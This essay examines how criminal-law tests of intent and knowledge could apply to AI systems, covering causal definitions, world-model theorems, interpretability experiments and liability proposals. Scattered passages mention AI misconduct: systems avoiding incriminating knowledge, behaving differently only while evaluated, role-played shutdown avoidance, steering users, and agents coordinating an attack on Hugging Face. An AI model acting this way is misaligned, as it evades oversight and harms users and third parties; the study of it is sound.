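The match for purpose also holds when someone is mistaken. Under the Code, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked the required mental state, so a court would judge Louis, who ran over his uncle by accident, by what he believed. Beliefs can also count against a defendant. In England, under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, someone can be guilty of attempting an impossible crime if he thought it was possible.

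Ward and colleagues deliberately leave knowledge out of their definition. They say that they are defining direct intent, and they use Bob's fire to show that the loss of the car falls outside it. No refinement of their test would show whether Bob knew about the car. He might know that it is next to the garage, or he might wrongly believe that Alice has driven it to work. If he doesn't care about the car, he lights the same fire in both cases, and in both he puts the matches away if the insurer is going to pay regardless. Guaranteeing outcomes can't distinguish the two cases, because what happens to the car doesn't affect what he stands to gain. Yet in the first case he destroys the car knowingly, while in the second he may be no more than negligent.

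### Testing what an agent believed

One way to tell the two Bobs apart would be to examine their internal states, which is sometimes possible with software. In another of Ashton's drone examples, the city is a grid of nine squares with the no-fly zone in the middle. The diagonal route through the zone has a length of 2.8 (two diagonal moves of about 1.4), and the shortest route around it has a length of 3.4. The drone's records show that it crossed the zone, but before setting off it had estimated the length of the trip at 3.4. It had therefore expected to fly around the zone, but a gust of wind blew it off course.

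Without such access, an observer can test what the agent believes by offering it a bet. Suppose that, just after Bob has lit the fire, somebody offers him a ticket that pays 1 if the car survives. He would pay at most 0.01 for it if he is 99% sure that the car will burn, but almost 1 if he thinks that the car is safely elsewhere. An agent that maximises expected utility will pay at most the probability it gives to the car's survival. This gives a behavioural definition of the belief that the Code requires: an agent regards a loss as practically certain if it wouldn't pay more than a tiny amount for a ticket that pays 1 if the loss doesn't happen.

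Bob has to get the ticket after he lights the fire, because if he got it earlier he might change his plan in order to win. The offer might also draw his attention to a car he hadn't thought about, much as naming the subject may have changed how GPT-4 interpreted the French text. Offering tickets on several nearby objects would partly solve this problem. To run the test on a language model, an experimenter would restore a copy to the moment after the act, and would also have to check that it took the stakes seriously.

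Once the agent's probabilities are known, the rest of the test is arithmetic. Ashton added oblique intent to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's causal definition of intention. Suppose the agent chooses action $a$, intending the outcome $\hat O=\hat o$. Let $P_a$ be its own probabilities given that action, and let $C$ be a threshold below 1. The agent obliquely intends the side effect $O^*=o^*$ if the two outcomes concern different variables and at least one of the following is true:

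$$\text{(a)}\quad P_a(O^*=o^*)>C \qquad\qquad \text{(b)}\quad P_a(O^*=o^*\mid \hat O=\hat o)>C$$

Clause (a) covers a side effect that is almost certain to follow from the act, and clause (b) covers one that is almost certain to happen if the plan succeeds.

The formula is flawed because neither clause requires the act to make any difference. If a modeller includes a variable for whether the sun rises tomorrow, the formula implies that Bob obliquely intends the sunrise. Ashton noticed a mild version of this problem, in which the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping. The verbal definition excludes the sunrise by requiring that the action cause the result. The formula could exclude it too if it also required that, in the agent's own model, the decision be an actual cause of the side effect.

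### A fire that may not catch

The two clauses can disagree when a plan is unlikely to succeed. Suppose the wood in Bob's garage is damp, so the fire catches with probability 0.2. If it catches, Bob loses the garage, the insurer pays, and Alice's car burns with probability 0.99. If it doesn't, nothing happens. Bob knows all this. Setting the fire is still worth it, since he expects to gain 0.2 × 40 = 8, and he still intends to get the payment and to destroy the garage as a means. The probability that Alice loses her car is

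$$0.2\times 0.99=0.198,$$

but it is 0.99 if Bob's plan succeeds. Suppose that the fire does catch and the car burns. Taking 0.95 as the threshold for near certainty, the tests give different answers:

| Test | Relevant probability | Did Bob know or intend that the car would burn? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, knowledge | 0.198 | no |
| *Woollin* direction | 0.198 | no |
| Law Commission's 1993 wording | 0.99 | yes |
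| Ashton's clause (a) | 0.198 | no |
| Ashton's clause (b) | 0.99 | yes |

To act knowingly under the Code, a person must be aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause the result. Bob thought that it probably wouldn't, so he was at most reckless. The Law Commission's 1993 proposal covers a result that someone knows would happen in the ordinary course of events "if he were to succeed in his purpose", but in 2015 the Commission concluded that reforming the law on violent offences didn't require a definition of intention.

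The argument for the 1993 wording is that a plan's unreliability shouldn't excuse the person who makes it. Ashton considers a bomb with a 1.5% chance of going off. If it explodes, the man who planted it collects the insurance and everyone on board dies. He accepted that they would die if his plan succeeded, as he would have with a reliable bomb. If he had wanted to kill them, the low odds of an explosion would have been no defence, so it seems odd to allow that defence when he was willing to kill them for money.

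One can reply that purpose depends on what a person is trying to do, whatever the odds, while knowledge depends on what he thinks will happen. A man who thinks his bomb will almost certainly fail doesn't think the passengers will die. On this view, the right charge is an aggravated form of recklessness. The choice matters for AI systems because many of them make large numbers of attempts that take few resources and are each unlikely to succeed. A developer who wants to prevent a system from knowingly causing harm would be safer using both clauses, since a planner that checks only clause (a) could pursue any number of plans that would be disastrous if they worked.

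It is also unclear whether clause (a) applies to each act separately or to a series of acts as a whole. Suppose each recommendation that a system makes has a one in a thousand chance of seriously harming the user. No single recommendation comes close to the threshold, but over 5,000 independent recommendations, the probability that at least one user is seriously harmed is $1-0.999^{5000}\approx 0.993$. The causal definitions usually treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, so a system that was aware of these figures would obliquely intend harm to somebody. The Code defines conduct as an act or, "where relevant, a series of acts", which allows either reading. The second reading is too broad if it applies to everyone, since a company that builds enough bridges can also be almost certain that one of its workers will die.

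### Circumstances and wilful blindness

Some crimes depend on a fact that the defendant can't change. For example, buying a painting is a crime only if the painting is stolen, and the purchase doesn't affect whether it is. The causal definition of intent excludes anything the agent believes it can't influence, so under that definition no buyer intends that a painting be stolen. The Code avoids this problem by using a different test for circumstances. A person acts purposely with respect to a circumstance if he is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it exists. A causal model can represent awareness and belief as beliefs, and hope as a higher utility if the painting is stolen, together with a nonzero probability that it is.

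GPT-4's translation raises the same issue, because the presence of dangerous instructions in the French text was a circumstance. GPT-4 passed them on knowingly only if it had recognised that the text contained them.

The Code also has a rule for people who avoid finding out. A person knows of an existing fact if he is aware of a "high probability" that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. A courier who thinks a package probably contains drugs, and takes care not to look, therefore counts as knowing about them. The rule doesn't extend to results. If 0.8 counts as a high probability, someone who is 80% sure that a painting is stolen can know that it is, while someone who is 80% sure that a fire will destroy a car doesn't know that it will. A formal test of knowledge therefore needs a stricter threshold for results than for facts.

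The rule covers an agent that suspects something and doesn't check, but not one that has no suspicions. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* raises the possibility that an algorithm could escape a finding of intent by misjudging the likelihood of harm. Training might favour such misjudgements if it penalises a system for harms it predicted but not for those it failed to predict. One sign would be that the system's beliefs are accurate except about facts that would incriminate it. An experimenter could also give the system an easy way to check such facts and see whether it checks less often when the answer might rule out a profitable action.

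A probability threshold can also be too strict. Suppose an offence consists of knowingly causing a death, and an assassin kills his target from so far away that he expected to miss. By the definition of knowledge alone he would be innocent, because he wasn't practically certain that the target would die. The Code prevents this by letting purpose satisfy any requirement of knowledge. Ashton's formula separates direct from oblique intent, which is convenient for sorting outcomes, but a test for the mental element of this offence must accept either.

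### The child in the burning house

The legal scholar J. C. Smith considered a father who throws his child from the window of a burning house. The child will certainly die if it stays, and will almost certainly suffer serious injuries from the fall. Smith thought that a person who acts to avoid a result shouldn't count as obliquely intending it, and Ashton's second condition for oblique intent comes from this view. If the child dies from the fall, the father didn't obliquely intend the death, since he was trying to prevent it. Under the same condition, the robot surgeon whose patient was very likely to die doesn't obliquely intend the patient's death.

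However, the condition doesn't cover the injuries, because the father's aim is the child's survival and a broken leg isn't the opposite of survival. By Ashton's definition, he obliquely intends the injuries. The *Woollin* test could be harsher, because the direction to juries includes serious bodily harm as well as death. If the child dies, the injuries meet both of the test's conditions, and the father would have the mental element of murder unless the jury used its freedom not to find intention.

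It seems more accurate to accept that the father knew he would injure the child, and to acquit him because he was right to do it, than to widen the condition to cover any harm less bad than the one the agent is trying to prevent. Ashton points out that the law's defence of necessity works this way and lies outside the theory of intent. This would separate the factual question of what an AI system expected from the question of whether the harm was justified. An investigator could answer the first from the system's probabilities, but would need a moral or legal standard for the second.

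### Harms that a system never considers

The tests of knowledge all assume that the agent has some probability for the harm. Two kinds of system may lack one. The first has a world model that could supply the probability, but never computes it because the harm is irrelevant to its goal. People do this too. Bob may have known that the car was next to the garage but not thought about it as he struck the match. The ticket would reveal what his model implies, but the Code requires that he be "aware" of the result. The experiment can't settle whether unused information amounts to awareness, because that is a legal question.

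The second kind has no variable for the harm. Ashton warned in 2020 that an AI system's set of states might not include the prohibited consequence, and that courts can't assume the system has common sense. A drone that represents only its position and fuel can't foresee that it will frighten a horse. Other systems learn to act well without a model of the world, so they don't predict any consequences. If intent depends on what the system foresaw, such systems might never count as intending to break a law, and owners would have a reason to prefer them.

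Ashton concludes that courts would have to accept this or apply an objective standard. The Code already has one for negligence, its lowest level, which depends on what a person should have been aware of. But that standard is based on a reasonable person, and jurors have a much better idea of what other people should notice than of what a drone should. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* discusses a proposal to ask instead what an algorithm could reasonably be expected to know given the state of the art. Expert witnesses would have to explain this to the court, and the answer would change as the technology improved.

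## When an optimiser has no matching mental state

The legal tests ask what was in a defendant's mind, while most of the experiments described so far measure behaviour. To get from one to the other, one needs an argument with four premises:

1. The system behaves as it would if it were optimising some utility.
2. The system represents that utility, and it has a causal model of how its actions affect it.
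3. These representations produce its choices.
4. A state that produces choices in this way is an intention.

All four premises hold for Bob. He behaves like someone who is after insurance money, he wants the money and believes a fire will bring it, he strikes the match because of that want and that belief, and this is what people ordinarily mean by intending to get the money. For an AI system, any of the premises can fail, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the next.

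The premise about behaviour is the easiest to satisfy. Many utility functions fit the same behaviour, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that one may be able to assign a utility function and beliefs even to a policy that acts purely at random. The premise is informative only if the goal still predicts the behaviour when an experimenter changes the situation. Suppose that a recommender has passed such tests and behaves in many situations as if it were maximising clicks.

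### What training selected for

A young squirrel buries nuts before it has ever seen a winter. Squirrels that buried nuts were more likely to survive the cold, so winter explains the behaviour very well, but the squirrel doesn't need any idea of winter to bury them.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same gap. A training program computes the reward and uses it to adjust the network's weights. The network may never receive the reward as an input, and the reward is usually no longer used after training. The claim that training selected a recommender for getting clicks is about the system's history, and it doesn't establish that the recommender now represents clicks and ranks posts by them. For example, training rewarded one of the CoinRun agents for getting the coin, but the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level.

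This limits what developers can learn by retraining the recommender in a simulation where polarisation brings no extra clicks. If the new version doesn't polarise people, the developers know that polarisation helped to select the original policy, but not that the policy contains anything that represents polarisation.

Looking at a system's internal states helps, but it may not reveal a goal. Biehl and Virgo give the example of a machine whose entire internal state is a number between 0 and 1. The number changes by a fixed formula with each input, and the machine outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. One can consistently interpret the number as the machine's confidence that some hidden variable has a certain value, and the outputs as the best actions for a certain reward, though the machine never observes that reward. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that the hidden variable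 and the goal are part of the interpretation and need only exist mathematically. Even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as influencing the world.

### What the world-model theorems prove

A system that represents no goal could still represent how the world works. "World model" is a loose term, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. Two theorems make this idea precise.

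Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment, and who has to make good decisions straight away, without experimenting. To do this reliably for many different treatments, the doctor must know how each one affects diseases and how the diseases relate to symptoms.

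The proof shows how an observer could work out the agent's model from its choices. For example, suppose someone bets on where the mouse's cheese is, knowing that it is on the right with probability 0.9. An experimenter announces a device that will move the cheese to the left with probability $q$ and otherwise leave it alone. The cheese is then on the right with probability $0.9(1-q)$. A good bettor switches from right to left when this falls below one half, which happens once $q$ exceeds $4/9$. An observer who sees where the bettor switches can calculate the 0.9. With enough mixtures of this kind, the observer can recover every probability and every arrow among the variables that affect the utility.

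The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent does well after changes to any variable in the environment, including those it can't observe, and it knows what has changed.
- Its decision affects its utility directly and not by changing the environment. This fits a bet or a diagnosis but not a robot that moves things. Richens and Everitt expect that the result extends to such cases.
- The best decision depends on how the environment works.
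- The observer knows the utility function.

If the agent's policy is slightly worse than the best one, the observer recovers a slightly inaccurate model, which may lack some of the weaker causal links.

Richens and colleagues then proved a similar result for agents that act repeatedly and change their surroundings. In this result, the observer varies the goal and keeps the environment fixed. Suppose the observer could tell the mouse to choose right twenty times, returning to the middle square each time, and to aim for either at most $k$ slips or more than $k$. The mouse shows which aim it has chosen by its first move. It slips with probability 0.25, so the median number of slips is 5. A perfect mouse chooses "more than $k$" up to $k=4$ and "at most $k$" from $k=5$ onwards. The observer divides the value at which the mouse switches, 5, by 20 to get the probability of slipping.

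In general, let $p$ be the probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, and $\hat p$ the observer's estimate. Let $n$ be the largest number of subgoals in the goals that the agent can handle. Its chance of success at each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then

$$|\hat p-p|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $p=0.25$, $\delta=0.2$ and $n=101$, the error is at most about 0.07. The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which every state is reachable from every other, and an agent that sees the whole state and never randomises. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agent violated the theorem's competence assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error.

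Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the assumptions that the agent sees everything and never randomises, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The result applies even if every state of the environment looks the same to the agent. For the goals in the proof, an optimal agent can then choose at the first step which of the two alternatives to aim for, and move at random until the outcome is settled. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it, and that the result might fail if the agent were penalised for being slow.

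These theorems only partly support the claim that capable agents represent what the second premise requires. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. A giant table listing the best decision for every possible change would satisfy the 2024 theorem, since an observer could extract the causal model from it, but the system would only be looking up answers.

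Nobody could build such a table for a realistic environment, which counts in favour of something more like a model. Suppose there are 30 variables with two values each. An experimenter can leave each one alone, fix it at either value or flip it, which gives $4^{30}$ combinations, about a billion billion. If each variable has at most three direct causes, a causal model needs at most 240 probabilities. A network that handles all the combinations with far fewer parameters than the table has entries must be exploiting some of this causal structure, although it could do so without an explicit model that it consults before acting.

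The theorems also leave gaps that matter for attributing intent. They give no evidence that the agent represents a utility, because the observer knows the utility in one theorem and supplies the goal in the other. They also don't guarantee that the agent has learned about rare outcomes. If the true probability is 0.001, the formula allows an error of about 0.005 for the same $\delta$ and $n$, which is five times the probability, so even a very competent agent might be unaware of a rare harm.

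The last gap concerns cause and effect within a single time step. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at reaching goals without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. But the direction of causation can determine whether an outcome is a means or a side effect. For the terror bomber, it mattered whether the deaths produced the appearance of death or the bombs produced both separately. An agent could pursue its goals perfectly without a model that distinguishes these cases, but it would need one to adapt to interventions on each variable.

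### Plans inside networks

To show that a representation produces choices, an experimenter has to change it and see whether the choices change too. Researchers could decode a map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activity, but altering single layers didn't change the model's moves. A model's written explanation may also have little to do with its choice. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers biased language models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote out reasoning that rationalised those answers.

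In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) intervened on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting what its actions would do.

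Bush and colleagues first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did much better than probes that saw only the board, so the network had computed something that wasn't easy to read from the board. Together, the predicted pushes traced routes from boxes to targets. Sometimes the agent seemed to lay out an obvious route and then replace it when it turned out to be blocked. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if it was still planning.

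For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long way to the same result. The agent normally took the short way. At every step, they added the activity pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and until the agent set off along the long route, they also added the pattern for the direction leading into it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type:

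| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe's patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, probe's patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely between sets, but the probe's patterns were clearly more effective. This is good evidence that the agent acted on the routes it represented.

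Rhyming verse provides a similar test for language models, which produce text one word or part of a word at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" by ending the second with "rabbit". They found activity representing both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. They had expected it to improvise until it reached the last word.

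When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. The words before the rhyme changed too. The original line compared the character's hunger to a starving rabbit, while a new one called it a powerful habit. They could also make the model end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. This intervention worked only at the line break. They found planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, and their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

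Maar and colleagues devised a much simpler version and ran it on 23 open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activity at the end of lines with one rhyme sound from the average for another sound, then added 1.5 times the difference at a single position near the end of the first line. Except for the weakest rhymers, the models then produced the new rhyme sound about as often as they normally produce the correct one. The words leading up to the rhyme also adapted to it. When the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had each model fill in the missing word, every model chose the planned rhyme sound more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt now called for a rhyme. In question answering, the planned noun also influenced the choice between "a" and "an" before the noun appeared.

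These experiments support the premise that representations produce choices, but only for small plans. The Sokoban agent's plan covers one level, and the language models' plans cover one line or one answer. A standing goal would have to persist across tasks and lead to different plans in different situations. The Sokoban agent showed a hint of this when it still got every box onto a target after the experimenters forced it off the short route. But habits for finishing levels could have the same effect, and Bush and colleagues didn't identify a state that represents wanting the boxes on the targets. To find one, researchers could look for activity that, when altered, makes the agent push boxes somewhere else in unfamiliar levels without impairing its ability to plan. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

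### Agents that learn values without consequences

Some systems may not have even small plans. In the simplest kind of model-free learning, the agent keeps a table of how much reward each action has tended to bring in each situation, and picks the action with the highest value. The argument against such an agent having intentions is that its table doesn't represent the results of actions, so it can't contain the belief that an act might produce a result.

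*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* replies that much human intention doesn't involve prediction either. The title refers to a popular distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon described intuition as recognising a familiar situation and retrieving a response from memory. A trained policy does much the same. Someone who locks the front door on the way out usually does so intentionally but without deliberating. The law doesn't treat all unreflective action as unintentional. A person who kills after losing control under provocation may be less culpable but isn't innocent, unlike someone who acts while asleep.

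The comparison with habits is weaker than it looks. The paper relies on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that a habitual act is intentional if it is guided by an intention the person could bring to mind and the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. People who lock the door out of habit once had a reason for locking it and still know what it is. An agent trained by trial and error acts quickly, as people do out of habit, but it never consciously formed a relevant intention.

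The paper suggests considering the policy together with the environment that trained it, and that a model-free agent may be intentional only in that combination. This is close to Kenton and colleagues' conclusion that the training process is the agent. It helps explain the policy's behaviour, but it places part of the intention in a simulation that may have ended months before the act. It also treats the reward as the agent's desire, an assumption that the CoinRun agent shows to be unreliable.

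A more promising suggestion in the paper draws on Antony Duff's test of failure, under which an agent intends an effect if it would regard the act as a failure without that effect. Many learning agents have a value function, which estimates how much reward to expect, so one can check whether an outcome falls short. The mouse that goes right expects a reward of 0.70. It gets 0.30 more than expected if it finds the cheese and 0.70 less if it doesn't. Slipping makes no difference by itself, because a mouse that slips and still finds the cheese also gets 0.30 more than expected. This measure of disappointment needs no model of consequences. However, it shows only that something went wrong, so an experimenter has to vary the outcomes one at a time to find out what was missing. The measure is also unavailable in some deployed systems, which keep the policy but not the value function.

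"Model-free" describes how developers built and trained a system, not what it contains. The Sokoban agent was model-free but still learned to predict where its boxes would go. According to Richens and colleagues, any agent that is competent at a wide enough range of goals with several steps must encode a world model, while an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal without one. The argument against intention is therefore strongest for narrow or short-sighted agents. For more capable agents, researchers have to examine what the network has learned. Calling it a System 1 thinker can't replace that examination, and the paper itself warns that psychologists dispute whether the two systems exist.

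### Whether the right causal role is enough

Even if experiments showed that a system represents a goal and a causal model, and that these produce its choices, philosophers would still disagree about whether it had an intention. Some think a system could have one without passing any test of its internal structure.

Dennett belongs to the latter group. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour over a wide range of situations, so the premises about internal representations aren't needed. He thought these beliefs and desires captured real patterns and were not just a useful fiction. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics but knew nothing of beliefs and desires. They could foresee each motion of a person buying shares, but they would miss the fact that many quite different motions would have led to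 the same purchase.

Dennett's view fits the causal tests well, and it fits how people judge what others want, which they do without inspecting anyone's brain. Ward and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often write that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing something, without making clear what that means. Under their behavioural definition, the phrase means that the system would act differently if the outcome were guaranteed, which can be tested. On Dennett's view, a system that passes enough tests of this kind has an intention in the only sense there is. Others would say that the definition makes the "as if" claim precise but does not show that the system really has an intention.

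The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that behaviour alone can't make a system intelligent. He described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass any test by conversation, but it only looks up replies, and the intelligence is that of the programmers who wrote them. If Block is right, a mental state requires the right kind of internal processing, and no experiment from outside can strictly prove that this processing is there. But his machine, like the table of decisions with a billion billion entries, is impossible to build. For systems that can exist, success across many unfamiliar situations is evidence of the processing Block requires, and interventions inside the network can test for it directly.

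Michael Bratman added a different requirement in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), where he argued that to intend something is to be committed to a plan. This commitment shapes later reasoning in ways that a desire doesn't. Someone who intends to fly to Boston on Friday stops weighing whether to go, starts working out how to get to the airport, and rules out dinner at home that night. They may still change their mind in light of new information, but they tend not to reconsider without a reason.

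Bratman's best-known example separates this from aiming at a result. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible, and the player knows this. Trying for both is still the best way to hit one. Bratman argues that the player doesn't intend to hit either target. Intending to hit both would be inconsistent with what the player believes, and the player has no reason to single out one of them.

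The causal definition gives a different answer. Suppose the player has a 0.3 chance of hitting each target and either hit is worth 1, so playing is worth 0.6. If the first hit were guaranteed in the settings where it happens, not playing would be worth only 0.3. If the second were also guaranteed in the settings where it happens, not playing would be worth 0.6, the same as playing. The player therefore intends each hit in the settings where it occurs. These intentions don't contradict each other because no setting contains both hits. This seems to explain correctly why the player acted, but it doesn't address commitment. A system that recalculates everything at each step and keeps no plan can satisfy the causal definition without having an intention in Bratman's sense.

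In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) draw on Bratman and on legal criteria to propose an intentionality score for AI systems. Evaluators rate five features of behaviour from 0 to 4: a stable purpose, foresight of consequences, self-initiated action, persistence over time, and a coherent fit between means and ends. The average places the system on one of five levels. A system that scored 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest level. It seems wrong to rate a system so highly for intention when it anticipates nothing. Chiappetta and Mahari present the score as a proposal that has not yet been validated, and warn that systems could behave this way only while being evaluated.

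More usefully, they argue that these features depend on design. Developers can, for example, reduce a system's persistence by limiting its memory, or its foresight by limiting how far ahead it plans. So the same language model could have something like Bratman's commitments in a product that stores its plans and lack them in one that doesn't.

Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against casually applying words like "believes" and "intends" to AI systems. Shanahan also doubts that the model is the right place to look for an intention. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character. It gives the example of a guessing game in which the model says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user asks what the object was and then regenerates that answer, the model may name a different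 object that also fits its earlier answers. A person who had thought of an object at the start would name the same one each time. The model seems to have had no particular object in mind, only a range of ways the character could continue.

The rhyme experiments qualify this view but don't refute it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had candidates for the last word of a line before it began the line, so it does sometimes prepare what it will say. But two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the same time, and the preparation covered only a few words. A model could plan within a sentence without having any plan for the rest of the conversation.

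Role play also makes it unclear whether an intention found by a test belongs to the model or to the character it is playing. GPT-4 steered its user towards saying "banana" because its instructions told it to, and there is no reason to think it would have done so otherwise. One could repeat Ward and colleagues' test with the same model in many roles. If an aim appears in only one role, it belongs to the character. Finding it in every role, including roles that should exclude it, would be better evidence of something in the model itself. A character's aims can still cause harm, because a model with access to real tools that plays an agent wanting to avoid shutdown can do the same damage as a model that really wants to avoid it.

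### Optimising together without a common intention

A system with several parts can pursue an outcome that none of the parts represents. Suppose, for illustration, that a company writes two fixed lists of posts, one calm and one angry. A script tries each list on a separate group of users, counts the clicks and keeps the list that got more. The angry posts are less popular in themselves, but they polarise people, and polarised users click more on everything. The average number of clicks per user is:

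| | Calm list | Angry list | List the script keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry posts polarise users | 100 | 120 | angry |
| All users are already polarised | 130 | 120 | calm |
| Nothing changes users' opinions | 100 | 90 | calm |

The system as a whole passes the causal tests. It would choose differently if posts had no effect on opinions, so it adapts to the consequences of its choice. It would also choose differently if polarisation were guaranteed, so by Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition it intends to polarise its users as a means to get clicks. But nothing in the system represents anybody's opinions. The lists are fixed, and the script compares two totals. The script arguably represents the goal, because it has a number for clicks, but it has no model of how the angry list produces them.

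The subjective definition doesn't apply, because the system has no subjective model to examine. The company's process would still have selected the angry list because it polarises people, which is useful to know, but nothing in the process would have had polarisation in mind. If an employee read the results, worked out why the angry list was winning and kept it running for that reason, the intention would be the employee's.

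Merging the parts into one agent may give better predictions, as with the actor and critic. But it doesn't supply the missing representation, because redrawing the diagram doesn't change what the parts contain.

When several capable agents work together, each may have its own intentions without any of them intending the joint result. For example, one agent might write sales messages, another pick the recipients most likely to buy, and a third send whatever it receives. If the likeliest buyers turn out to be people with dementia, the three agents together exploit vulnerable people. Yet the writer doesn't know who will read the messages, the selector has only predicted sales, and the sender knows neither what the messages promise nor why these people are on the list. The knowledge needed to intend the exploitation might be split among the agents, or missing altogether.

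Sharing an intention takes more than acting in ways that fit together. In Bratman's account of shared activity, each participant intends that the group do the activity and that it do so through plans that mesh, and all of this is common knowledge among them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer to this than the sales agents do, because they discussed the attack on a message board and some joined to follow an assignment or a division of labour. An experimenter could test whether such agents share an aim by telling one of them that another's part of the work had failed. An agent committed to the joint result would try to repair the failure or change its own part, while one that was only doing its own job would carry on.

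## What courts and legislators can do with an attribution of intent

No court could convict an AI system, even if an experiment established that it intended a harm. The law treats AI systems as property, so they have no rights or duties, and nobody can sue or prosecute them. A finding about a system's aims can still be evidence about the people who built, sold or used it. It can also matter when a statute ties those people's duties to what the system does.

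In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the backup driver, whose attention was on a streaming device. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) see a pattern in which the law may blame the nearest human when an automated system fails, however little control that person had.

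### Punishing the system or the people around it

The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch coined the term "hard AI crime" for the most difficult cases. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* describes these as cases where a system does something that would be a crime if a human did it, having learned to do so without instructions from its makers or owners. Abbott and Sarch argue that punishing the system itself would be coherent, since the law already punishes corporations. Punishment might deter developers and express society's condemnation of the harm. But they reject the idea because it would be costly and require radical legal changes. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

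Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that punishing an AI model also raises a practical problem. If a court punishes one running copy of the model, the user can open a new chat and start again, but punishing the whole model also punishes every copy that did nothing wrong.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin assume that current AI systems don't have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depends on intention, people could escape it by acting through an AI system. Ayres and Balkin would therefore apply objective standards, such as a duty of reasonable care or strict liability, to the people and companies that design, deploy and use these systems.

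Ayres and Balkin use libel as an example. In the United States, a public figure who sues for libel has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Nobody can show either about a language model. The rule exists to avoid scaring people out of public debate, and a program can't be scared. Ayres and Balkin would treat a false statement from a model more like an injury from a defective product, and give companies incentives to install filters. For copyright, they would give a defence to companies that take enough reasonable steps to reduce infringement, rather than have each output litigated separately.

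This approach spares courts from needing a theory of machine minds, but a system's aims still affect which precautions are reasonable. Suppose a recommender polarises its users. If this is a by-product of a few popular posts, removing those posts may be enough. If polarisation is the recommender's means of getting clicks, it will probably replace them with other polarising posts, and the company has to change what the recommender optimises. A causal test of intention can therefore help set the standard of care even if nobody's liability depends on intent.

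### What the owner knew

Ashton would use an algorithm's intent as evidence of its owner's intent. Someone who uses an AI system to commit a crime is already guilty, just as if they had used any other tool. An owner who only expected that the system might commit a crime is harder to convict. A person who knows that a human agent is likely to commit a crime can be guilty as an accessory, but only if the agent then commits it. Legally, an AI system can't commit a crime, so its owner can't be an accessory.

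Ashton argues that an agreed definition of intent would make it harder for owners to say they didn't know what their algorithm intended. Owners who deliberately avoided finding out might be wilfully blind, which courts sometimes treat as knowledge. Ashton doesn't claim that intent in the algorithm proves intent in the owner.

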